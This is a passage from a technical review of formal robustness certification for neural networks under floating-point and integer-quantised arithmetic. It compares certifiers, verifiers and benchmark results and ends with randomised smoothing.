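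| Network | Hidden layers | ε | Real arithmetic | FP32, Standard | FP32, Hybrid-Centre | FP32, Measured-Radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.62 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.80 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 30.14 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 5 | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 78.21 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 8 | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.59 | 85.66 |
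| EMNIST-Balanced | 8 | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 75.80 | 76.24 |

On MNIST, Standard mode loses the certificates of 24 of the 10,000 test images, and Measured-Radii mode recovers 15 of them. On CIFAR-10, Standard mode loses 2,722 certificates, and Measured-Radii mode recovers 1,405 of them. CIFAR-10 verified robust accuracy, which counts only correctly classified inputs, falls from 35.95% to 16.96% in Standard mode and to 27.52% in Measured-Radii mode.

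A lost certificate may still be correct. Murray's search at these same radii found no counterexample for the three image networks as trained, so most of the loss probably comes from worst-case bounds that exceed the real errors. In FP64 the bounds are so small that no certificates are lost.

The check is also fast. The certifier first computes each network's spectral norms, which takes 5.5 seconds to just over three minutes. Each input then takes 2 to 8 milliseconds in Standard mode and 5 to 16 in Measured-Radii mode on a laptop processor. For CIFAR-10, computing the norms takes tens of hours with the exact rational arithmetic of Tobler and colleagues. Murray's certifier, which computes them in FP64 and adds a proven bound on its own rounding error, takes 19.5 seconds.

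The certifier's code has been checked less rigorously than the theorem behind it. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, which he wrote with generative AI tools. Its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the verified certifier's outputs on the three networks of Tobler and colleagues. For the floating-point part, Murray relied on a careful audit.

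He also ran the networks in a simple NumPy program that rounds each operation separately, as the theorem assumes, rather than in a production runtime.

### Why CIFAR-10 loses most

The loss on CIFAR-10 is 27.2 percentage points, more than four times the next largest. To explain it, Murray compares the two amounts that the check subtracts from the observed margin, dividing the average rounding term, E_centre + E_ball, by the average Lipschitz term, L·ε. Both averages are over all test inputs and competing classes.

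| Network | Input radius ÷ ε | Rounding term ÷ Lipschitz term |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-ByClass | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, width 512 | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

The input radius is the length of the input plus ε. Allowing for rounding raises the required margin by about 8% on average for EMNIST-ByClass and more than doubles it for CIFAR-10.

The rounding term grows with the length of the input, and the Lipschitz term grows with ε. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each and an average input radius of 29.2, compared with 10.6 for EMNIST-ByClass, which increases the rounding term. The ε for CIFAR-10 is also less than half that for EMNIST-ByClass, which reduces the Lipschitz term and makes rounding larger relative to it.

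Murray attributes the loss to the task rather than the scale of the network, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 points. This control is good but imperfect, since the relative rounding term is about 14 times as large for CIFAR-10 as for EMNIST, while the input radius relative to ε is only about 6 times as large. One likely reason for this gap is the first layer, which sums 3,072 products per neuron for CIFAR-10 and 784 for EMNIST, so its worst-case rounding factor is about four times as large for CIFAR-10.

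Network size does affect the loss when the task stays the same. Murray trained HIGGS networks with hidden layers of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons. The certified rate in real arithmetic stayed near 82.5%, but the loss in Standard mode rose from 0.42 to 5.93 points. In Measured-Radii mode, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

On CIFAR-10, attacks showed that at least 33.4% of test images are not robust at this radius. The real-arithmetic check, which ignores rounding, certifies 46.1% and leaves 20.5% undecided. In Standard mode for FP32, the undecided share grows to 47.7%.

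### Comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly belongs to ERAN, a collection of verifiers from ETH Zürich that also includes DeepZ and DeepPoly. According to Murray, ERAN is the only other publicly available verifier that accounts for floating-point execution and has worked on networks of this size.

GPUPoly can certify an FP32 network as shipped, but it then performs its own analysis in FP32 too, and the outward rounding in that analysis makes its bounds much wider. Murray therefore made a second version that analyses the network in FP64 and widens each product by the unit roundoff of FP32. This version does not fully allow for FP32 rounding in the additions or for rounding of the input, so it is not sound for the FP32 network and certifies more inputs than a sound version would. The table gives verified robust accuracy in percent, with Murray's certifier in Measured-Radii mode for FP32.

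| Network | Murray's certifier, real arithmetic | Murray's certifier, FP32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, generous FP32 version | GPUPoly, FP32 as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
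| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The effect of accounting for rounding is clearest on CIFAR-10. In real arithmetic, GPUPoly certifies more images than the Lipschitz check does, but it loses over nine-tenths of those certificates when it allows for FP32 rounding, even in the generous version.

GPUPoly loses so many because it uses the coefficients it widens at one layer in the matrix multiplication for the next. Interval widths cannot cancel, so they grow with the absolute values of the weights. In Murray's recursion, the error from earlier layers grows mainly with the smaller norm ‖W‖. In the earlier example with ‖W‖ = 2 and ‖|W|‖ = 6, an error would roughly double at each layer under Murray's method, while the widths could grow up to sixfold.

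The two tools also certify different sets of inputs. Murray's tool certifies a Euclidean ball around each input, while GPUPoly certifies a box that limits the change to each pixel. To compare them, Murray divided the ball's radius ε by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives the largest box that fits inside the ball. For MNIST, a radius of 0.3 becomes a per-pixel limit of 0.3/28, or about 0.0107. The comparison therefore favours GPUPoly, because it had a smaller set to certify.

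The choice of networks favours Murray's certifier, because globally robust training prepares a network for the kind of check he uses. This may explain part of the large gap on Fashion MNIST in real arithmetic. It matters less when each tool is compared with its own real-arithmetic result, which is the better measure of how the tool handles rounding. Murray's certifier keeps 76.6% of its real-arithmetic verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the other four networks. The generous version of GPUPoly keeps 99.6% on MNIST and between 1.3% and 70% on the others.

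### No certificates in FP16

In FP16, Murray's certifier certified no inputs in any of its three modes. The generous version of GPUPoly, adapted to FP16, also certified none. For three of its five networks, its bounds were too wide to confirm the predicted class of any unperturbed image. On MNIST, it confirmed the predicted class of 6,244 unperturbed images but certified none of them over the perturbation ball.

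These results reflect the size of the error bounds and are not evidence that the networks are fragile. Murray's analysis assumes that the network also accumulates its dot products in FP16. For the 784 inputs of the MNIST network, this gives a worst-case factor γₙ of 0.47, so the bound allows an error of nearly half the sum of the absolute products in the first layer alone. For CIFAR-10, n·u is 1.5, which exceeds the certifier's limit of 1, so the certifier rejects the network outright.

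Murray did not test BFloat16. With BFloat16 accumulation, the certifier would be unable to certify any of the six networks, since each has a layer with more than 256 inputs.

Murray's tests do not cover FP16 networks with FP32 accumulation, but the two-format version of κ gives a rough estimate for them. Rounding only the outputs to FP16 makes κ about 11 times as large as in a pure FP32 network for a layer with 784 inputs, and about 65 times as large for a layer with 128 inputs. The rounding term is nearly proportional to κ when κ is small, so for the EMNIST-ByClass network it would rise from 0.08 times the Lipschitz term to somewhere between 0.9 and 5 times.

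Even at the lower end, this network would do about as badly as CIFAR-10 in FP32, where Standard mode loses more than half of the certificates. FP32 accumulation would therefore make FP16 certificates possible, but many would probably still be lost. Measurements in FP64 could recover some of them. With BFloat16 outputs, the rounding term would be seven to eight times as large.

### Verifying the network's source code

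Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Unlike a file of weights, C code specifies the number format and the order of operations. General-purpose software verifiers can try to prove that no input makes the program violate a stated condition.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification problems in C with FP32 arithmetic. The problems range from single activation functions to full networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The condition to be verified holds in 450 of them, and some input violates it in the other 462.

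The activation function SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1. In real arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but rounding can make it fall in floating point. In FP32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Murray's theorem excludes activation functions that round in this way, but a software verifier can in principle handle them.

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per problem. In the table, a false alarm is a reported violation that does not exist, and a false proof is a real violation that the tool missed.

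| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. False proofs are the most serious errors for certification because they correspond to false certificates. Only PeSCo produced any, in 10 of the 34 cases where it declared a program safe.

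Many of the false alarms involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, for which the tools had no code to analyse. When Manino and colleagues supplied an implementation from a standard C library, CBMC and Pinaka raised almost no false alarms on these problems.

Network size is a greater obstacle. The collection includes 331 problems converted from an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, on networks with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of them and the other seven tools solved none. ESBMC, which made no errors, solved 16 of 108 problems on networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound. In that group, it proved safety only for the narrowest networks, which have fewer than 80 parameters, compared with 216,000 in Murray's smallest network.

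The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems but made ten errors, while the 2026 version made none but solved only 114. All five authors help develop ESBMC, though they ran it without changes.

The correct answers in the collection vary in certainty. Manino and colleagues established many of them by construction or by testing every possible FP32 input. For the safe problems from the competition, they had to rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic. For the unsafe ones, they reran the known counterexamples in the C code and removed 2 of 208 problems because none of their counterexamples still worked.

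### Integer programming and changing summation orders

Complete verifiers based on integer programming can also allow for rounding. Murray describes one, FMIPVerify, which Yang and colleagues presented in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024). It formulates verification as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and uses intervals of real numbers to cover the floating-point results. Yang and colleagues tested it on networks about a tenth of the size of Murray's, which classified MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. It is unclear whether the method could handle full-sized images.

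The research group at the University of Szeged that built networks with order-dependent behaviour is working on a verifier to detect them. Szász (2026) announces two versions, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, in the February 2026 slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*. Both use an algorithm designed to cover the different results that floating-point addition can give in different orders. Szász claims that only this approach can bound the errors these networks rely on, but describes the work as in preparation for publication and reports no certified rates or running times.

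Such measurements would show whether the method is tighter than Murray's bound, which also covers every order of addition but certified nothing on the altered networks with large biases.

### Numerical tolerance in the verification competition

Some of these problems come from VNN-COMP, a competition where research groups compare their verifiers on common networks. According to Murray, several leading entrants, including α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own computations. The organisers, however, have to check counterexamples by running the network in floating point.

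*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's rules. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The true answer is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. The organisers ignore any network output the tool reports and recompute it from the counterexample's input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. A verifier with a correct proof in real arithmetic could therefore lose 150 points because of a counterexample that exists only through rounding.

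In VNN-COMP editions before 2026, the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this can cause contradictions. One tool can prove the original property while another finds a counterexample slightly outside the permitted region, and the rules would accept both answers.

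Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the output computed by a fixed version of ONNX Runtime also satisfies the output conditions exactly, the counterexample overrides any claim that the property holds. If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that claimed the property holds.

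Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Fixing the software makes the competition's results reproducible, but another implementation might classify the same borderline input differently. The tolerance would also be of little use for networks in 16-bit formats. Neighbouring FP16 values near 10 are 1/128 apart, about 78 times the tolerance, so rounding a single logit could introduce an error larger than the tolerance.

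## Experiments on integer-quantised networks

A margin above 2D guarantees that a certificate transfers to the integer network, but many certificates with smaller margins may also transfer. Researchers can find out how many do by verifying both networks exactly on the same inputs and comparing the results.

### Verdicts on 244 digits

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, made this comparison for a small MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They trained it in floating point and then quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits without further training. The images kept their original 8 bits per pixel.

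For each of 300 test images, they asked whether a small change could make the network choose a wrong class. Every pixel could change by one grey level in the first 200 images and by two in the rest. Reluplex, a complete verifier, answered for the real-arithmetic network, and a verifier that models every integer operation answered for the quantised ones. At least one of them ran out of time on 56 images. For the remaining 244, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

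| Bits | Robust in both networks | Robust only in real arithmetic | Robust only after quantisation | Vulnerable in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A real-arithmetic certificate is false if the quantised network is not robust on the same image. Of the 223 images on which the real-arithmetic network was robust, 27% had false certificates at 6 bits, 7% at 7 bits, 3% at 8 bits and less than 0.5% at 9 and 10 bits. The opposite error was less common. At 6 bits, the quantised network was robust on eight images that a user relying on the real-arithmetic verdicts would have rejected.

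Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) had already reported the same counts in a preprint with the same title. The two papers describe a single experiment, so the later one is not an independent replication.

Much of the failure at 6 bits is ordinary loss of accuracy. An image counts as vulnerable if the network misclassifies it even without perturbation, and the 6-bit network misclassified 65 of the 244 unperturbed images, compared with 13 for the floating-point network. It classified only 9 of its 74 vulnerable images correctly before perturbation. At least 52 of the 61 false certificates therefore fail at x itself, and a developer could detect them by running the quantised network once on each unperturbed image. The number of the seven false certificates at 8 bits that this test would catch cannot be determined from the totals.

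The rates are less certain because 56 of the 300 images are missing. Solvers tend to need the most time for inputs close to a decision boundary, where the two networks are also most likely to disagree, so the full set may have contained a larger share of false certificates.

Attacks did not always transfer either. Among images vulnerable in both networks, the attacks that Reluplex found failed on four of 20 images (20%) against the 10-bit network and one of 17 (6%) against the 7-bit network. Giacobbe and colleagues infer that attacks on more precise networks have to be more targeted, but these small counts are weak evidence for a trend.

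### Robustness and the number of bits

The number of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10.

Rounding alone can cause this. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two and to 3/8 with three. Suppose a hidden neuron has the value 5/16, class A's logit is five times that value, and class B's logit is fixed at 1.5:

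| Fractional bits | Hidden value | Logit of A | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.5 | A |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | B |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1.875 | A |
| Real arithmetic | 5/16 | 1.5625 | A |

The second fractional bit reduces the hidden value's error from 3/16 to 1/16, but the remaining error pushes A's logit below B's. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input and four hidden neurons in which an extra fractional bit can also remove robustness. Around one input, the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. Around another, it is robust only with two. A certificate for the 10-bit version of a network therefore does not cover the 8-bit version, or vice versa.

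Separating accuracy from robustness makes the effect of bit-width look smaller:

| Network | Correctly classified | Correct and robust | Correct but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 179 | 170 | 9 |
| 7 bits | 224 | 211 | 13 |
| 8 bits | 225 | 217 | 8 |
| 9 bits | 230 | 223 | 7 |
| 10 bits | 233 | 223 | 10 |
| Original | 231 | 223 | 8 |

In each version, 3% to 6% of the correctly classified images were vulnerable, so few that the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. For this network and these small perturbations, using fewer bits mainly reduced accuracy.

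Other training methods can give a different result. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding while the network learns. Accuracy was similar at all bit-widths, but robustness improved greatly with more bits.

In tasks other than image classification, too, worst-case behaviour can change while average error barely does. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics marks and calculated how far the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. The largest possible change was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average test error stayed between 4.1% and 4.6%.

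### Verifying the integer network bit by bit

The exact verifier behind these counts represents every number in the network as a string of bits. It encodes each neuron as a formula that multiplies and adds the integers, shifts the sum right to rescale it, adds the bias and clamps the result. It then requires that the input lie in the perturbation ball and that some other class have a larger logit than the correct one. An SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for an input that satisfies all the formulas and requirements. Any input it finds is a counterexample for the integer network. If it proves that none exists, the image is robust.

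The formula needs enough bits for the largest possible sum. A sum of 64 products of 10-bit numbers, for instance, fits into 26 bits.

The order of the additions greatly affected solving time. When the formula added the products from left to right, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and exceeded the 16-hour limit at every higher bit-width. Giacobbe and colleagues then split each sum repeatedly into equal halves, which reduced the median to 18 minutes at 6 bits. Regrouping can change the result in a floating-point network, but not here, because integer addition is exact. The time still roughly doubled with most additional bits, reaching 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits. Reluplex solved most of the real-arithmetic cases almost instantly.

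Giacobbe and colleagues report that the whole comparison took about 8,000 hours of processor time. They also verified a 6-bit convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, trained with simulated rounding, that classified 98.47% of the test images correctly. For changes of one grey level, they proved 193 of 198 correctly classified images robust, found attacks on three and ran out of time on two. For changes of two grey levels, they proved 159 of 195 robust, found attacks on two and ran out of time on 34. The 7-bit version of this network was too hard for the solver, and Reluplex failed on the original because of numerical instability, so verdicts could not be compared between versions.

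A less computationally intensive alternative is to attack the quantised network directly and treat a failed attack as a sign of robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues tried a gradient-based attack, which missed between two and four vulnerable images at each bit-width from 6 to 9 and none at 10. A failed attack is therefore fairly good evidence of robustness on this network, but it does not prove it.

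Exact verification also requires an exact description of the device. The 2020 paper defines rescaling as rounding towards zero but encodes it as an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. The two agree for positive sums, but a sum of −2.5 steps becomes −2 under the definition and −3 under the shift. If a positive bias is then added, the one-step difference can remain after the ReLU. The encoding is correct for hardware that shifts in this way, but hardware that rounds towards zero would need a different formula.

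### PSPACE-hardness

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, looked for a theoretical reason why integer networks take so much longer to verify. Verifying real-arithmetic ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a counterexample may be extremely hard to find but is quick to check. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also contains much harder problems, although nobody has proved this.

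The proof starts from logical formulas of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d...". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Showing that it is true means specifying the right b for every a, the right d for every combination of a and c, and so on. With k "for every" variables, a table of these choices can need 2ᵏ entries. The proof stores the whole table in the bits of a single number and constructs a network that operates on numbers of this size. The network's description stays short because it gives the bit-width as a binary numeral, so a width of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, takes only 21 digits.

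The theorem allows numbers of any width. When the width is fixed at 8 bits, as in an INT8 network, anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, so the search for one is still in NP. The theorem therefore does not establish that INT8 networks are harder to verify than real-arithmetic ones, although Henzinger and colleagues offer it as an explanation for the gap in running times.

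They also give a more practical reason. A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, which suits the linear-programming methods in real-arithmetic verifiers. On an 8-bit grid, the same function is a staircase with up to 256 flat steps, which makes these methods very inefficient.

Three changes together made the verifier up to a thousand times as fast as earlier tools: it uses interval bounds to find values that cannot change within the perturbation ball, gives each remaining variable only as many bits as it needs, and removes redundant calculations from the formula.

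### Integer programming

An integer program can describe rounding with ordinary inequalities. If S is the rescaled sum, then y is S rounded to the nearest integer when y is an integer and

S − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ S + 0.5.

For a sum of 11.125 steps, y must lie between 10.625 and 11.625, so the only possible integer is 11. Clamping requires extra yes-or-no variables to mark whether the value is below, within or above the available range.

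The verifier QVIP uses at most four times as many such constraints as the network has neurons. As with the bit-vector method, interval bounds remove many of the yes-or-no variables before the solver starts. Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks with 858 to 894 neurons and 4 to 10 bits. It was about a hundred times as fast as the best earlier verifier for such networks and could handle changes of up to 30 grey levels per pixel.

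QVIP can also compute the largest radius at which an input is robust. It uses binary search, which works because a network that is robust in a ball is robust in every smaller ball around the same input. The largest radius is more informative than a yes or no at one chosen radius, because it lets a developer compare bit-widths even when an image is robust at the chosen radius under all of them.

QVIP's speed comes with a small loss of certainty because it relies on Gurobi, whose floating-point rounding could affect the result when a sum lies almost exactly halfway between two integers. Boolector avoids this problem by working on the bits themselves.

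### QEBVerif: error bounds on larger networks

Experiments on larger networks have used QEBVerif, which bounds the difference between a network and its quantised version. Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. The smallest came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and the others were MNIST classifiers.

The MNIST experiments used 30 images for each network and allowed every pixel to change by up to three grey levels. Each task was to check whether the predicted class's logit always stayed within a given distance of its original value. With distances of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, this gave 150 tasks per bit-width. The table shows how many of them the symbolic version of the difference analysis proved without an integer-programming solver.

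| Hidden layers | Neurons | Proved at 4 bits | Proved at 6 bits | Proved at 8 bits | Average width of error interval at 8 bits | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 894 | 88 | 130 | 136 | 1.02 | 1.3 s |
| 2 × 100 | 994 | 49 | 88 | 108 | 2.14 | 3 s |
| 3 × 100 | 1,094 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 3.48 | 5 s |
| 2 × 512 | 1,818 | 35 | 102 | 128 | 2.39 | 22 s |
| 4 × 1,024 | 4,890 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 6.20 | about 5 min |

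Depth loosens the bounds more than width does. The network with three layers of 100 neurons has looser bounds than the one with two layers of 512, because each additional layer propagates earlier errors and adds its own. The property in an unproved task may still hold, so these counts measure how much the analysis can prove, not the actual errors.

The bounds are large for transferring a certificate. If the interval of width 6.2 were centred on zero, the logit could move by 3.1 in either direction. With a similar bound for the competing class, the certificate would need a margin of 6.2 in real arithmetic. Subtracting separate output intervals for the two networks gives a much wider interval, averaging 226.

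Zhang and colleagues then added the integer-programming solver, with a limit of one hour per task. They left out the largest network to save time and computing resources. The percentages they report correspond to these counts for 2,700 tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difference analysis alone | 1,625 | 60.19% |
| With the solver | 2,313 | 85.67% |
| With the solver and the difference bounds as extra constraints | 2,392 | 88.59% |

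The difference analysis can only prove an error bound, while the solver can also refute one. The experiments ran on a machine with 96 processor cores and a terabyte of memory.

Zhang and colleagues also compared quantisation error with robustness, using the smallest MNIST network at 4 and 8 bits. They checked 30 images at radii of 3, 5 and 7 grey levels. As the radius grew, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its error bounds hardly changed, while the 4-bit version became less robust and its errors grew. They suspect that with fewer bits, a perturbation more easily causes a large change in the hidden neurons. This is plausible, but the comparison involves only one architecture and two bit-widths, and the 4-bit network could be less robust for other reasons.

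### Training a quantised network to pass the check

Lechner and colleagues train the quantised network so that a simple interval check succeeds, whereas all the methods described so far are for proving properties of a finished network.

Quantisation-aware interval bound propagation adjusts the weights to improve the integer network's interval bounds over a ball around each training image, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to improve the network's output for the image itself. The method aims to raise the correct class's lower bound above the upper bounds of all other classes.

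Rounding interferes with this kind of training, which relies on gradients. If a value of 10.41 rounds down to 10, a tiny change to a weight still gives 10, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to improve the weight. Lechner and colleagues use a common remedy, the straight-through estimator, which keeps the rounding when computing the limits but ignores it when computing the gradients. This approximation doesn't affect the final certificate, because the verifier checks the finished network with the correct rounding.

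Interval checks run on GPUs, unlike the constraint solvers behind the earlier methods. Lechner and colleagues report that their approach clearly outperforms previous methods for certifying quantised networks against changes to every pixel. They also warn that low precision makes training with interval checks difficult. Rounding can widen an interval by almost a full step at each layer. A step is 1/255 of the range with 8 bits but 1/15 with 4 bits, so at 4 bits a few layers of rounding can widen an interval to cover much of the range.

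Developers must also train the network for the purpose and cannot apply the method to one they have already deployed.

### CoMPAQt: restoring the original class

More recently, *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) introduced CoMPAQt, a system that corrects the quantised network's answer when it might differ from the floating-point network's. CoMPAQt is based on the observation that the two networks disagree near decision boundaries, where the quantised network's margin is small.

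Before deployment, CoMPAQt computes a threshold for every class. For class A, the threshold is the largest margin with which the quantised network predicts A on any input that the original network assigns to another class. At run time, the device compares each prediction's margin with the predicted class's threshold. If the margin is larger, the original network must predict the same class. Otherwise, the system calls a correction mechanism. The check adds almost no computation, because the quantised network has already computed the logits.

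Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate such disagreements with a small 4-bit network whose step is 1/15. With its second input at zero, the original network gives class A a logit of 0.9x − 0.63, or zero if that is negative, and class B a fixed logit of 0.01. At x = 0.7, A's logit is 0, so the network predicts B. Quantisation turns 0.7 into 11/15 and the weight 0.9 into 14/15. The hidden value becomes 0.054, which rounds to one step, or 0.067, and the quantised network predicts A with a margin of 0.057. If the second input always stays at zero, this is also the threshold for class A:

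| x | Original network | Quantised network | Quantised margin | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | B | A | 0.057 | correct the answer |
| 0.72 | A | A | 0.057 | correct the answer, unnecessarily |
| 0.80 | A | A | 0.123 | accept |

The check cannot distinguish 0.70 from 0.72, because both inputs become 11/15. Unnecessary corrections cost computing time but do not cause errors.

The threshold is related to the transfer rule. If quantisation moves every logit by at most D across the input space, the quantised margin is at most 2D wherever the quantised and original networks predict different classes, so the exact threshold is also at most 2D. It can be much lower, because only errors that change the predicted class affect it.

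Computing the threshold is difficult because it has to hold for every possible input, not just those in one ball. An exact integer program would need ten binary variables for each 8-bit neuron, compared with one for a ReLU. CoMPAQt replaces each neuron's staircase function with a band that extends half a step above and below the exact value, which reduces the number to two per neuron, or one if the neuron cannot saturate. It also limits the difference between corresponding neurons in the two networks, much as QEBVerif does. The band can make the threshold higher than necessary but never too low.

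Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer two ways to correct an answer. One keeps several versions of the network with increasing precision and moves to the next until the answer passes its check. The other uses a group of low-precision networks and marks the answer as uncertain if none of them passes. They tested both on MNIST, ACAS Xu and two sets of tabular data:

| | Increasing precision | Group of low-precision networks |
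|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original network | 100%, guaranteed for every input | 99.994% on test data |
| Computing cost compared with the original network | 3.8 times lower | 4.1 times lower |
| Computing cost compared with ordinary quantisation | 1.4 times higher | 1.03 times higher |

The guarantee of agreement at each input also solves the transfer problem. If the corrected system predicts the same class as the original network at every input, every true certificate for the original network also holds for the corrected system, however small the margin. The group of low-precision networks gives this protection only if an input marked as uncertain counts as a failure.

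The 3.8-fold saving is an average and could shrink under attack. An attacker who sends inputs with small margins can force the system to repeatedly use the networks that need more computation.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen model the floating-point network's weights and activations as real numbers so, despite the title, the guarantee does not account for rounding in that network. When its top two logits are almost equal, an FP32 network could still disagree with the corrected system.

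### Differences from deployed integer networks

These methods describe their integer networks in different ways, and none of the descriptions matches every device:

| Method | Scale | Rounding when rescaling | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vector verifier of 2020 | power of two | down, by a bit shift | integers |
| QVIP | power of two | to nearest | integers |
| QEBVerif | power of two | to nearest | integers |
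| Quantisation-aware interval training | any multiplier, usually a power of two | down | integers |
| CoMPAQt | any | to nearest | real numbers |

All five use a zero-point of 0 and fix their scales in advance, so they do not cover systems that choose scales during inference. Their formulas add the products without overflow, which is realistic for a 32-bit accumulator but not for a 16-bit one. They quantise both weights and activations, so they omit the floating-point rounding errors in networks with INT4 weights and FP16 activations.

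CoMPAQt treats biases differently from the integer-only scheme of Jacob and colleagues, which rounds each bias to a whole number of accumulator units. The difference is tiny, but it could still put a value close to a rounding threshold one step away from the value in CoMPAQt's model. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen state that their algorithms extend to other quantisation schemes, and a developer would need such an extension before relying on the guarantee for an integer-only device.

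The networks in these experiments are also small. The largest in the constraint-solver experiments with exact robustness proofs is the 6-bit convolutional network, which has 2,238 neurons. QEBVerif's largest network has 4,890 neurons and about four million parameters, but there the tool bounded quantisation error and did not certify robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledged that even their 890-neuron network was small compared with the image classifiers in use at the time.

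## Statistical certificates from sampling the deployed network

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks than constraint solvers, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. It runs the network many times on noisy copies of an input and counts how often the network predicts each class. The certificate is statistical, meaning it holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

### From votes to a radius

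Let f be an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the class that f is most likely to predict. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, restate the theorem behind the method, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If f predicts class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g predicts A at every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

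R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so the votes at x limit how different the votes at x′ can be. In the worst case, f separates A from the other classes along a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′. A's probability at distance d is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which falls to 1/2 at d = R.

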